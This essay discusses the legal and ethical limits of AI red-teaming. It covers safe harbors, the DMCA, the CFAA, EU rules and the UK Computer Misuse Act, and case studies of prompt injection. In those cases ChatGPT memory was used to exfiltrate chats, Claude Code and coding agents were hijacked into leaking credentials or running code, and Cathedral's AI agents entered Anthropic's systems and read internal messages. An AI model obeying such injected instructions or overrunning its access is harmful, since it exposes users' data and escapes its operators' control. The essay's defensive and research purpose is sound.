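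The next set of exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030. On 28 October 2026 the U.S. Copyright Office announced that it intended to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, which will need a full review. The office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* lists good-faith security research among the existing exemptions, so that protection is likely to continue. The office has also sorted proposals for new or wider exemptions into ten classes. *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One* (Gayed, 2026) summarizes them and mentions captioning, disc playback, smart televisions, video games and repair, but no class for AI red-teaming.

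The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) sets 7 December 2026 as the deadline for supporters' evidence, 22 February 2027 for opponents' and 22 March for replies. Petitions for new exemptions were due by 24 August. Anyone who wants an AI exemption but missed that date will probably have to wait for the cycle that ends in 2030.

### The safe harbor that researchers proposed in 2024

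US law leaves red-teamers exposed to lawsuits and account bans, and it protects research on unsafe behaviour least. Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies to close these gaps with two voluntary commitments.

The legal safe harbor is a company's promise not to sue or threaten anyone who does good-faith research and follows its disclosure policy. The company would treat the research as authorised under the CFAA, make no DMCA claim and waive any of its terms that restricted the research. If somebody else sued the researcher, the company would say that the research was done in good faith. The promise would cover research into any behaviour that the company's usage policy forbids, so a study of hate speech would have the same protection as one of data theft.

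Longpre and colleagues say that this promise protects researchers from civil claims but not from prosecution. That slightly understates the protection. A prosecutor who charges someone with accessing a computer without authorisation has to prove the lack of authorisation, which is difficult if the owner has granted it in writing. The promise doesn't protect researchers from charges under laws that don't depend on the owner's consent, such as those on illegal content.

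The technical safe harbor deals with account bans. The company would make all reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts, would not use its own interests as grounds for restricting research, and would reinstate accounts suspended by mistake. It would also offer an access programme with independent review and a transparent appeals process.

Both commitments depend on who decides what counts as good faith. For the legal safe harbor, Longpre and colleagues' most important condition is that companies should not have sole discretion over this, as Meta and Anthropic did at the time. Researchers would have to be able to justify their conduct afterwards, in court if necessary. For accounts, they would let universities, government bodies or civil society groups approve researchers in advance. Each organisation would have its own access keys and be responsible for any misuse traced to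 them. The University of Michigan had already played a similar role for researchers who wanted Meta's social media data. Companies unwilling to let others approve researchers could keep that decision themselves and publish the criteria and outcomes of their appeals.

Developers' worry that attackers could pose as researchers is a fairly weak objection to the legal safe harbor. The protection depends on what a person did, so someone who stole data or never reported the flaw would not qualify, and misusing the model would still be illegal. An attacker might report a flaw for cover while secretly exploiting it, but a promise not to sue over the research would not excuse the exploitation.

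The objection is stronger against the technical safe harbor, because automatic blocks have to take effect before any appeal. Having universities approve researchers in advance makes a company less likely to protect an attacker's account, but it excludes people without an institution, including many good bug hunters. A company might reasonably let only approved researchers work on the most dangerous subjects, and protect everyone else's work on ordinary flaws by reviewing suspensions quickly.

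Suppose the maker of the email assistant had adopted both commitments before it called the red-teamer's proof of concept theoretical. The decoy exploit would very likely be protected. Researchers must test only systems that are in scope, and the assistant stays in scope even if the developer rejects this finding. The red-teamer could also publish the details after an agreed period from the date of the report, usually 90 days, unless releasing them would break the law. The developer couldn't extend that period by refusing to fix the flaw.

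The proposal's weak point is that its protection depends on a disclosure policy the company writes. The company could permit little exploitation or leave the publication date open, and a researcher who broke those rules would lose the protection. The proposal would work better with a fixed maximum delay before publication that companies could not change.

A safe harbor from lawsuits also does little against subtler pressure. Longpre's talk *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming* lists, among other fears, that researchers who upset an AI company may not get a job there later.

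### Promises that companies have made since

Eleven months after the proposal, Klyman, Longpre and colleagues (2025) found in *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* that no major developer of foundation models, the large models on which other companies build products, offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluation. They urged policymakers to make a safe harbor a top priority. Three of them had already made the case to the US government in June 2024. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) complained that Congress encouraged companies to protect security research but had not yet done the same for AI safety research. Congress has not written protection for that research into the CFAA.

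The most substantial private response in the United States is the safe harbor statement for AI research that HackerOne (2026) launched on 20 January. It extends a 2022 statement for ordinary software, and Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, told CyberScoop that it was also meant to build on the Justice Department's policy. It covers more than the department's definition, because it also protects people who study AI safety and unintended outputs.

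If a company has adopted the statement, its dismissal of a finding should not end the protection. The statement authorises good-faith research, and a researcher can act in good faith even if the company disagrees with the result. The red-teamer still has to respect the programme's limits on exploitation. Protection for publishing is less certain, because a promise not to sue over testing does not commit the company to accepting an early advisory, and the programme's disclosure rules still apply.

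HackerOne also notes that when an exploit exposes personal data, privacy laws don't always make clear whether the company has to report it as a data breach. A broad statement of authorisation may help the company distinguish research from a breach, which gives companies their own reason to adopt one. A red-teamer who uses only decoys avoids the problem.

### The European Union's code and product rules

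The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes further than the American promises on publication. Companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused.

That chapter asks developers of the most capable models to give independent evaluators free access after release. Signatories also promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against those evaluators for testing the model or publishing what they find. In return, the evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential data, endanger the public or use their findings as threats. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure. That procedure can't delay publication by more than 30 business days after the company learns of the findings, unless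 a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for example because publication would materially increase a systemic risk.

This promise addresses dismissed findings better than almost any other instrument. The period starts when the company learns of the finding, so rejecting the report gains it no extra time, and the conditions don't stop an evaluator from building stronger evidence in the meantime. But few red-teamers would benefit, because the promise is for evaluators who receive access under the code, and it concerns systemic risks such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control. Someone who tests an email assistant through a customer account is probably not covered. Evaluators might also find the promise hard to enforce, since the companies made it as part of their dealings with regulators.

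The Cyber Resilience Act covers more ordinary products, namely hardware and software sold in the EU and the online services they need to work. The email assistant would probably fall under it as a phone app, but perhaps not as a website with no product attached. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to notify the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. From 11 December 2027, they will also have to fix vulnerabilities without delay, have a coordinated disclosure policy, and provide a contact address for vulnerability reports.

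The later rules could make a working exploit more useful. Manufacturers will have to sell products without known exploitable vulnerabilities. Under the law, a vulnerability is exploitable if an adversary could effectively use it under practical operating conditions. A developer who dismisses a finding as theoretical is denying that it meets this definition. A decoy exploit that works on the released product with its default settings would be strong evidence that the developer is wrong, and ignoring it could put the developer in breach of the law.

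But the Act does not give researchers a defence against hacking charges or a right to publish. National laws govern both, and they vary. Belgium protects people who look for vulnerabilities without permission if they report them promptly and do no more than is necessary and proportionate. They also need the national cybersecurity centre's agreement to publish. Portugal adopted a similar exemption in December 2025, with conditions that include reporting the flaw immediately and seeking no profit beyond normal pay. Under either law, a red-teamer can defend an exploit built after a dismissal if the earlier evidence really was insufficient. In Belgium, the cybersecurity centre still decides whether the red-teamer can publish, even if the developer has dismissed the finding or objects to publication.

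### Reform in the United Kingdom

Parliament passed Britain's Computer Misuse Act of 1990 without a defence for good-faith research. The Act makes it an offence to knowingly try to gain access without permission from whoever is entitled to control that access. Prosecutors may decline to pursue a researcher who had good motives, but the access is still unlawful. The decoy test should be defensible where a customer is using their own mailboxes normally. It is riskier if the developer's terms forbid such tests, because British law has no equivalent of *Van Buren* establishing that a breach of terms alone is not an offence.

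The Act is also stricter than the CFAA about publishing. Section 3A, added in 2006, makes it an offence to supply a program or data believing that it is likely to be used to commit a computer crime, even if the supplier doesn't want the crime to happen. If a red-teamer warned a developer that criminals would use an exploit, then posted the complete code while the product was still unfixed, the warning would be evidence of that belief. Publishing a warning without the code would carry much less risk.

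Campaigners have long asked for a statutory defence, and members of the House of Lords tried and failed to add one to a data bill in the winter of 2024–25. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at a change that would protect researchers who find and share vulnerabilities, provided they met certain safeguards. Those safeguards will determine how much the change helps researchers whose findings are dismissed. If researchers may do only what is needed to identify a flaw, legislators will have to decide whether they can do more when the developer refuses to believe them. "Sharing" a vulnerability could also mean telling the developer, a public body or everyone.

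## Building a harmless demonstration and showing it in private

A red-teamer who has permission to go further, or at least a good argument for it, still has to choose a demonstration that answers the developer's objection without exposing anyone's data. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, has tried this with several AI companies and published enough dates to show what each attempt changed.

### The ChatGPT memory report

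In 2024 OpenAI gave ChatGPT a memory that carries facts about a user from one conversation to the next. The feature was on by default. Rehberger tested whether a stranger could write to it through a document in an online drive, an uploaded image or a web page, and described the results in *ChatGPT*, a post on his blog, Embrace The Red. The document and the image worked. He could create dozens of false memories at once or delete all the real ones, and ChatGPT used the false ones in later chats. The web page failed at first, and worked only some of the time after he changed it.

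OpenAI closed Rehberger's report that May as a "Model Safety Issue", not a security vulnerability. He did not know why. He objected that a stranger who can change a user's stored memories has damaged the integrity of that data. Integrity is one of the three properties in the CVE programme's definition of a vulnerability, so the first report arguably contained all the proof the definition requires. But some of the memories he planted were as mild as a liking for ice cream and cookies, and a reviewer could easily have seen the result as a few false facts in a chatbot's memory.

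In June he sent OpenAI an end-to-end exploit, which he later described in Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*. The victim asks ChatGPT's Mac app to read an untrusted page or document. Instructions in it plant a memory, and from then on the app sends everything the user types and every reply to the attacker's server, even in new conversations.

OpenAI already knew about both flaws used in the exploit. Rehberger had reported in April 2023 that an attacker could get data out of ChatGPT by making it load an image from the attacker's server. In December 2023 OpenAI added a check, but only to the web version. The iPhone app was still vulnerable, and so were the Mac and Android apps OpenAI released in 2024. The leak alone affected a single chat, but the June exploit proved that with a planted memory, one visit to a bad page could expose every later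 chat until the user noticed the memory and deleted it.

OpenAI fixed the Mac app in September 2024, about three months after it received the exploit, and Rehberger presented the attack at a conference on 20 September. The fix stopped the app from leaking data through images, but web pages and documents could still plant memories, so he advised users to check theirs regularly. The exploit therefore only partly reversed the dismissal, because OpenAI fixed the leak, which it had already treated as a security problem in 2023, but not the memory flaw it had called a safety issue in May.

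Rehberger also contested that label by demonstrating a different kind of harm. In Embrace The Red's *Sorry, ChatGPT Is Under Maintenance*, he showed that a planted memory could stop ChatGPT from working for a user across sessions. He had now shown that the same flaw could damage integrity, confidentiality and availability.

The leak also came back. In October 2024 he reported several ways around OpenAI's image check. Some still worked in 2025, when he used one to build an exploit that could also steal the user's past chats. According to Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection*, he asked OpenAI for updates several times over a month and received none. He then published his account without the text of the attack.

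### Rehberger's reports to Anthropic and Microsoft

Some of Rehberger's reports succeeded the first time. In Embrace The Red's *Claude Code*, he recounts telling Anthropic on 26 May 2025 that Claude Code could leak data through ordinary network commands, which it ran without asking the user. He suggested making the agent ask first. Anthropic rated the flaw 7.1 out of 10 and reported a fix on 6 June, and the flaw received a CVE. Willison's *The Summer of Johann* lists another Rehberger finding with a CVE, an attack that ran code through GitHub Copilot, the coding assistant from Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub. Security teams already have categories for stolen data and for code that runs without permission, which probably helped in both cases.

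Anthropic reacted differently that October to another finding that involved stolen data. Claude can run code with limited network access, and Rehberger found that a malicious document could make it upload the user's data to an attacker's Anthropic account. He had a complete exploit and demonstrated it by stealing a conversation he had made up. He reported the flaw on 25 October, and Anthropic closed the report an hour later as out of scope, saying it considered this a model safety issue.

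Rehberger published the story in Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* but withheld the exact text of the attack. On 30 October Anthropic confirmed that such flaws were in scope and that it should not have closed the report. Rehberger attributed the closure to a "process hiccup". SecurityWeek reported that the company contacted him after he had published. The publicity may have prompted Anthropic to look again, although the company could have caught the mistake by itself. A stronger exploit would not have helped, because Anthropic had misapplied its own scope rules. A red-teamer whose report is rejected within an hour should first quote the relevant rule and ask for a second reviewer.

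In the summer of 2026, Rehberger failed to persuade Anthropic with a working exploit. It targeted Claude Code's Auto Mode, in which the agent decides for itself which tools to run. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* described how a request to summarise a web page could end with the agent running a stranger's code. Rehberger tried three variants five times each, and they worked 60% to 80% of the time. The code contacted a remote server and opened the computer's calculator. In another version, it started a second Claude Code session, which ran a few commands to identify the user and the computer, opened the calculator and wrote files into the home folder. Anthropic replied that Auto Mode was working as designed. In Rehberger's paraphrase, the company regards the mode as a convenience backed by a best-effort filter and doesn't guarantee its security.

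Rehberger partly agreed with Anthropic, since he thinks the real protection has to come from running the agent in a sandbox with limited network access. They disagreed about what Anthropic should promise the product's users, so a more damaging program would not have been better evidence.

### Three coding agents

Aonan Guan, a security engineer, found the same weakness in products from three companies. GitHub can automatically start an AI agent when somebody files an issue or a pull request (a proposed change to a project's code). The agent reads what the person wrote and has access to the project's credentials, the keys and tokens that let software use paid services or change the code. Guan showed that an outsider's text could make the agent reveal those credentials.

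In October 2025, Guan reported the first flaw, which was in Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review. Anthropic asked whether the technique could also steal more sensitive data, such as GitHub tokens, and he confirmed that it could. In November the company raised the flaw's severity rating from 9.3 to 9.4 out of 10 and paid him $100, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*.

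The new evidence hardly changed the rating, which was already critical, but Anthropic's question is a good model for other developers. From it, Guan learned which evidence was missing and could supply it with one more test. The question also came close to being permission for that test. When a developer calls a finding theoretical without asking such a question, the red-teamer can ask what an attacker would have to reach before the developer treated the finding as a vulnerability.

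Guan then tested Google's and GitHub's agents with help from Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University, as SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reported. Google paid $1,337, according to Guan's own account, reproduced in ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026). GitHub closed his report as informative, giving the odd combination of reasons that the issue was known and that GitHub had been unable to reproduce it.

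Guan took apart the agent's program rather than attempt a more damaging theft, and found a filter that GitHub had written to keep credentials away from the commands the agent runs. GitHub had evidently meant to prevent this leak, so it could hardly argue that the leak didn't matter. The company reopened the report and paid him $500 in March 2026, though it still described the exposure as a known limitation of its design. Other red-teamers could use the same argument, but they should first check that the product's terms allow them to take the program apart. The developer's documentation or release notes may contain an equally clear promise to prevent the problem they found.

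None of the three companies published an advisory or assigned a CVE, so people who had pinned their projects to an older version had no notice that they should update. Anthropic added a warning to its documentation and blocked the command Guan had used, but he pointed out that another command would get the same result. The danger to an average project was smaller than a rating of 9.4 suggests, because GitHub by default withholds credentials when a pull request comes from an outsider's copy of the project. In the Copilot case, somebody on the project also had to assign the issue to the agent, although they could not see the instructions hidden in the issue.

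Guan and Rehberger are both skilled and well known, and most of these details come from their own accounts. Developers may be less likely to reconsider findings from less prominent people. Even so, both repairs were partial. OpenAI closed the image route but left the memory flaw, and Anthropic blocked one command but left others. A working exploit encourages the developer to fix the path shown in the video, which may be only one of many.

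### How to convince without harming

A red-teamer should use only accounts opened for the test. This protects strangers and strengthens the evidence, because nobody can argue that an old conversation or a stored memory caused the behaviour. Homakov and Shreateh both temporarily lost access to their own accounts after using other people's. If a flaw affects only administrators or employees, the red-teamer can ask the developer to provide a test account with those rights or to run the test.

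The payload, which is whatever the attack does once it succeeds, should prove control and do nothing else. For an attack that runs code, the traditional choice is opening a calculator. For the email assistant, the payload is sending the decoy document to an outside address. The decoy should contain a made-up phrase that appears nowhere else, so that its arrival there shows the attack worked. A public web page with planted instructions may work on any assistant that reads it, a danger that older demonstrations rarely had. The red-teamer should put such a page behind a password and write the instructions so that they apply only to the decoy.

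A red-teamer can prove that private data is within reach without reading it. Retrieving a decoy they planted themselves, or making a change that the developer can find in its logs, is usually enough. If somebody else's data appears unexpectedly, the red-teamer should stop, note the time and what they saw, and tell the developer without keeping a copy of the data.

The stopping point is easiest to respect if the red-teamer writes it down before starting, as a question and the observation that would answer it. For the email assistant, the question is whether a stranger's text can cause data to leave the mailbox. That question is answered once the made-up figures arrive, and trying the calendar next would be a new test that needs its own justification.

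Models behave inconsistently, so the plan also needs to set the number of attempts. OpenAI's bounty accepts attacks that work at least half the time. The table gives the chance that an attack with a true success rate of exactly 50% would do at least as well as each result by luck.

| Result | Chance of doing at least this well |
| --- | --- |
| 3 successes in 5 attempts | 50% |
| 4 successes in 5 attempts | 19% |
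| 14 successes in 20 attempts | 6% |

Rehberger's five attempts per variant were enough to show that the Auto Mode attack was possible, but too few to measure how reliable it was. Running twenty takes little more effort when only a decoy is at risk.

The red-teamer should also run the test another 20 times with the same mock email, minus the planted instructions, because the email assistant might send something by mistake. Rehberger warned that ChatGPT sometimes used its memory tool at random, without any attack. If the email assistant sends the decoy 14 times with the instructions and never without them, the instructions are the cause.

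The record should cover every attempt, including the failures, and name the account used for testing. A screen recording helps a reviewer who can't get the attack to work. The record also protects the red-teamer, because the developer can check it against its own logs and see that the testing went no further than the red-teamer claims.

After the demonstration, the red-teamer should take down the test page, remove planted memories, delete the decoy from the outside server and cancel any credentials the test exposed. If an agent has posted a key in a public comment, as the agents did in Guan's demonstrations, cancelling it is urgent because anyone who sees it can use it. Using a disposable key created for the test limits that risk. The red-teamer should keep the record as evidence, with any secrets removed, and one encrypted copy of the attack to check the repair.

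### Hacktron's pull request

Two recent intrusions, at OpenAI and at Anthropic, are good tests of these rules. In both, a security company entered the developer's real systems and said it had limited the harm. Neither followed a dismissed finding, so they can't show whether a dismissal justifies going further.

Three researchers at the security company Hacktron broke into OpenAI's community forum early on 25 July 2026. *Hacking OpenAI* (rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, 2026) describes how they combined a flaw in the forum's software with one in OpenAI's login system. Anyone who logged in to the forum could have lost control of their ChatGPT account and of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Many people connect those accounts to other services, including email and private code repositories.

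The team reported the problem through OpenAI's bounty programme between 08:00 and 10:00 UTC. That afternoon they entered several employees' accounts and used one employee's Codex to open a harmless pull request in OpenAI's internal code. They added this to their report, alerted friends at OpenAI and stopped testing at about 15:30. OpenAI confirmed a fix at 22:49. It later paid them $6,500, but said that testing the forum, which another company hosts, was "explicitly excluded" from the bounty.

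The pull request was a clever payload. It didn't change OpenAI's code, because a pull request only proposes a change, and OpenAI could find it in its own records. It showed, without any need to copy code, that an outsider could act inside the company. rootxharsh and colleagues write that they chose it to avoid learning anything sensitive. They also had a clear stopping point and published a timeline accurate to within a couple of hours.

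They failed the first rule, though, because the accounts belonged to OpenAI's employees. They could have proved the login flaw by opening a ChatGPT account of their own, logging in to the forum with it and taking it over. OpenAI already knew which of its employees had connected Codex to internal code, so it could have worked out the rest. Even if the team wanted to prove the whole chain, one employee's account would have been enough.

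Breaking into the forum is harder to excuse, since OpenAI had excluded it. The researchers had been studying the forum software on their own copy, and could have demonstrated that flaw there without touching anyone else's server. But OpenAI would have had to take their word that the two flaws worked together on the live site. If OpenAI had then called the combination theoretical, the researchers would have had a reason to ask for permission to test it. Their timeline lists no such reply, and shows only a few hours between the first report and their access to the employees' accounts.

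The speed of the repair is some evidence in their favour. OpenAI fixed the problem about 14 hours after the first report, but took three months to fix the ChatGPT memory exploit. However, taking over employees' accounts is an emergency for any company, and OpenAI might have acted as quickly on the morning's report alone.

### Cathedral and Anthropic

On 26 October 2026 Cathedral, a startup founded by former staff of Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency, disclosed that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. The agents got in through other companies' software for sales, human resources and IT. According to *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026), they reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and internal messages about Anthropic's advanced models. Anthropic confirmed the entry but said the agents had not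 reached customers' conversations, its source code or its model weights.

Anthropic disputes much of the rest. According to *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026), Anthropic said Cathedral had spent days failing to break into Anthropic's own software before it turned to a supplier's. Anthropic also said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day.

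The two sides also disagree about Cathedral's conduct. Chowdhary wrote that the test took place under Anthropic's programme for outside researchers. Anthropic says that Cathedral did not disclose all of its testing and overstated what the findings meant for national security. Cathedral says it followed good research practice and kept access to data to the absolute minimum.

If Cathedral had logged every action its agents took, the log could settle part of this. Anthropic could compare it with its own log and identify anything missing. Cathedral's log would also show how long the attack took, which is unclear because "under 12 hours" and "days" may be counted from different starting points.

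A log would not settle how little access would have been enough, and Cathedral's position on this looks weak. Access to one salary system would have proved that an outsider could get in. Anthropic knows what the system contains and could have judged the damage without anybody opening a record. Cathedral's agents also appear to have read some of the internal messages, since Cathedral described what they were about. It makes little difference that a program read them, because their text may have gone to whichever company ran the model and may remain in its logs.

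Agents also make a stopping point harder to enforce. A person who sees a list of salaries can stop there, while an agent told to find a way in may carry on to the next system. Testers should build the limit into the software, for example by letting the agent try a login but requiring a person's approval before the agent opens anything behind it.

Anthropic's permission may not have been enough either. A company can authorise tests of its own systems, but probably not of servers a supplier runs. Neither side has named the suppliers, so outsiders can't tell who owned the systems the agents entered. Hacktron had the same difficulty with the forum. A red-teamer who finds that an attack leads through a third company's servers should stop and ask that company for permission.

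### Presenting the demonstration

If the developer has closed the original report, the red-teamer can contest the decision or file a new report. Contesting makes sense when the developer's reason was mistaken, as in Guan's dispute with GitHub. A new report is better when the demonstration proves a different harm, as Rehberger's did in June 2024. It should cite the old report's number and explain the difference in a sentence, or a hurried reviewer may close it as a duplicate.

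For the email assistant, the first line of the report might read, "A stranger's email can make the assistant send a private document to an outside address." Next the red-teamer should quote the developer's objection and answer it with what the test showed. If the developer relied on a filter for outgoing mail, for instance, the red-teamer can point out that the decoy got past the filter with the default settings. The report should also state what the test did not establish, such as whether the attack works on business accounts.

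Developers tend to repair only the path they have seen, so it helps to ask them to decide both how they will stop data from leaving by this route and whether a stranger's text should be able to direct the assistant at all. If asked for both decisions about ChatGPT's memory, OpenAI could have offered its September fix for the first, but it would have had to state openly that it was leaving the second problem alone. Proposing a repair makes both decisions easier. For the memory flaw, Rehberger suggested that ChatGPT should always ask the user before it deletes all memories.

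Red-teamers should send the exploit through the developer's reporting channel. They can alert a contact on social media that an urgent report is waiting, as Hacktron did, as long as the message leaves out the method. If the developer can't reproduce the attack, the red-teamer can offer to run it on a video call while the developer's staff watch their own logs.

The red-teamer should also offer to test the fix. If the attack used to work 70% of the time, 20 failures in a row are convincing evidence that it has stopped working. If it worked only 10% of the time, 20 straight failures would happen by luck about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰) even if the developer had changed nothing, and it would take 29 to bring that chance below 5%. The original wording may also stop working while the flaw remains. Rehberger's memory exploit stopped working in July 2024, two months before OpenAI's fix, and he got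 it working again with different text.

Sometimes the developer will accept every fact in the demonstration and still decline to act, as Anthropic did over Auto Mode. A second private exploit would then prove nothing new. The red-teamer can instead ask the developer to tell customers plainly what the product does not protect them from. This requires no repair and is hard to refuse if the behaviour really is intended.

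## When the proof itself is dangerous or illegal

The decoy test on the email assistant is harmless because the stolen figures are made up. Some AI findings can't be proved with a decoy. To prove in full that a model gives strangers usable instructions for a weapon, a red-teamer has to obtain the instructions. To prove that an image generator will produce sexual images of children, they have to produce one. Using only their own account doesn't help, because the output itself is harmful.

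### Information hazards

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called this kind of danger an information hazard, which he defined as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and causes harm or enables somebody to cause it. Three of his categories, summarised in *Types of information hazards* on the Effective Altruism Forum, matter here. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. An attention hazard comes from pointing people towards something dangerous that is already known.

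A private written claim that a model's biological safeguards fail creates almost no hazard. Making the same claim publicly creates an attention hazard, because attackers learn which product to try. An outline of the technique is an idea hazard. In a full transcript, both the prompt and the answer are data hazards. A fix may make the prompt useless, at least on that model, but the answer remains as dangerous as before. An exploit for the email assistant loses most of its value once everybody has the fix, so a weapons transcript is worse in this respect.

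The transcript is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it proves that the model answered but not that the answer is correct. Bostrom's definition covers only true information, so a recipe that fails is not a hazard in his sense, and few red-teamers have the training to tell whether a recipe would work. The only complete test would be to follow the instructions, which nobody should do to persuade a developer, so the developer can always reply that the answer might not work.

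Keeping the transcript is also risky. Someone could steal it, and a red-teamer who pastes it into another company's model for a second opinion gives that company a copy. In Britain, the Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offence to possess information likely to be useful to a terrorist, although it allows a defence of reasonable excuse. A red-teamer would be unwise to rely on that defence for a file they didn't need.

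### The toxins that passed DNA screening

Researchers at Microsoft faced a similar problem in biology and found evidence that was both strong enough and safe to produce. DNA synthesis companies make DNA to order from sequences their customers send. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, an early version of the research, calls this step a key choke point because it turns a digital design into physical instructions for making a protein. The companies use software to check whether an order resembles a known dangerous sequence, but Horvitz explains in *The Paraphrase Project* that such software was not necessarily built to recognise engineered sequences.

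Bruce Wittmann, a bioengineer at Microsoft, used AI tools to design proteins that might mimic poisons such as ricin and botulinum toxin. According to *Made-to-order bioweapons?*, a news story about the research, the team called this a "red team" exercise. The researchers wanted to know whether DNA companies would notice if someone ordered the sequences.

In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (*Science*, 2025), Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues used freely available design software to create more than 75,000 variants of known dangerous proteins and ran them through four commercial screening systems, as heise online's *Study* reported. Thousands passed undetected. The test took place on computers, so nobody had to make a toxin.

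The sequences were predictions, and the team acknowledged that it was unclear how the resulting proteins would perform in the real world, according to GlobalSpec, an engineering news site. So a company that wanted to do nothing could have called the finding theoretical.

That reply would have been irrelevant, because screening software has to judge an order before anybody makes the protein. If the software passes a redesigned sequence that may well still be toxic, it has failed, even if that protein later turns out to be harmless. The variants did have to be plausible, since missing one that certainly doesn't work hardly matters. Wittmann and colleagues therefore paid particular attention to variants more likely to have kept the original protein's function.

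A red-teamer can use this approach by making a claim that harmless evidence can fully support. For example, showing that screening software misses certain sequences takes only a computer, while proving that a terrorist could make ricin this way would require a laboratory and breaking the law.

The companies didn't dismiss the finding. They worked with Wittmann's team on patches that updated the lists of threats and adjusted the software. In a second trial, the patched tools caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences. The patches were in use by the time *Science* published the paper on 2 October 2025. Wittmann had run the exercise by the end of 2024, at least nine months before the journal paper appeared, though the early version described the work in the meantime.

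The team also kept its most sensitive data and code out of the open paper. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a nonprofit in Geneva, controls access to them. Applicants state who they are, where they work and what they want the material for, and biosecurity experts review each request. The material is divided into tiers by hazard, so someone who needs only a summary doesn't receive the designs. Approved users sign agreements that can require them to keep the material secret.

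A common complaint about withheld evidence is that nobody else can check it. Tiered access addresses this, though it too favours people with an institution behind them. Most AI red-teamers have a harder problem than Microsoft had, because the DNA companies could improve their software within months, while nobody knows how to guarantee that a language model never answers a forbidden question. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre noted that even the improved screening looks for known proteins of concern, and that predicting dangerous proteins nobody has yet made remains a significant challenge.

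### Images that testers may not make

A red-teamer may have to decide whether proving that a model gives weapons instructions is worth the danger, but British law already settles the question for sexual images of children. The UK government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) confirms that making, possessing or distributing them is illegal even when AI generates them. One reason is that such images often show real children, including past victims of abuse, and offenders use them for grooming and blackmail.

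The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF, 2025), a British charity that works to remove child sexual abuse images from the internet, warned that testers could commit an offence even by accidentally creating one. Home Office minister Lord Hanson also told the House of Lords that testers could be prosecuted for images they made during tests (Hansard, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025). Text can be illegal too, because Britain bans possession of material that gives advice on abusing children.

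A red-teamer should therefore never build this exploit, even if the developer dismisses the finding. Keeping a complete record, as is usually advised, would also make matters worse because the record would contain the illegal material. If an image of this kind appears during some other test, the red-teamer should stop and take legal advice before doing anything else with it. Sending it to the developer as evidence could count as distribution. The red-teamer can instead give the developer the account name and the time, so that its staff can handle it under their own legal procedures.

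American law is less absolute but still dangerous for testers. In *Addressing Computer-Generated Child Sex Abuse Imagery*, Pfefferkorn (2024) examined the constitutional limits on prosecuting people over computer-generated images. In 2002 the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on images that only appear to show minors. Prosecutors can still bring charges over obscene images and those that show an identifiable child. A tester can't know in advance which kind a model will produce, so the ruling offers little reassurance.

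Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford University, has since argued for a change in the law. Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* describes Stanford research that recommended Congress create a safe harbor for companies that test their models for this material. The subject became more urgent in December 2025, when Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, generated a sexualised image of two girls who looked between 12 and 16. Tech Policy Press' *The Policy Implications of Grok's Mass Digital Undressing Spree* reports that Grok's account on X posted an apology in response to a user's prompt.

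Pfefferkorn wrote in *The New York Times* the following month that companies are afraid to test rigorously because the law doesn't properly distinguish well-meaning testers from malicious users. Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy* quotes her argument at length. Pfefferkorn called for immediate hearings in Congress. According to Newser, she compared the testers' situation with that of security researchers before 2022, when the Justice Department adopted its policy on good-faith research. That policy covers hacking charges, so it doesn't protect anyone from prosecution for making an illegal image.

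The Grok case supports her argument, because when testers can't look for a failure, ordinary users and offenders may be the first to find it. But a general exemption for research would be dangerous, since it would give offenders cover and every successful test would create more of the material. Her proposal is narrower and mainly concerns companies testing their own models, so an outsider whose report xAI had dismissed would still be unable to prove the point.

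### Britain's authorised testers

Britain has chosen to approve testers in advance. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* became law on 29 April, according to *Online Safety*, a briefing by the law firm Osborne Clarke, and its sections on testing came into force on 29 June. The Act allows the Secretary of State to make regulations that give authorised testers a defence. A tester is protected only once those regulations are in force and the Secretary of State has authorised that tester.

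The UK government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum* says the details of authorised testing belong in regulations because AI changes too quickly for Parliament to write them into the Act. Both Houses must approve the regulations, but the government can then authorise individual testers without another vote. It can attach conditions, suspend or withdraw an authorisation, and charge fees. The regulations may also make it a crime, punishable by a fine, for an authorised tester to break the conditions. A tester who exceeded the agreed test to convince a sceptical developer could therefore lose their authorisation or be fined.

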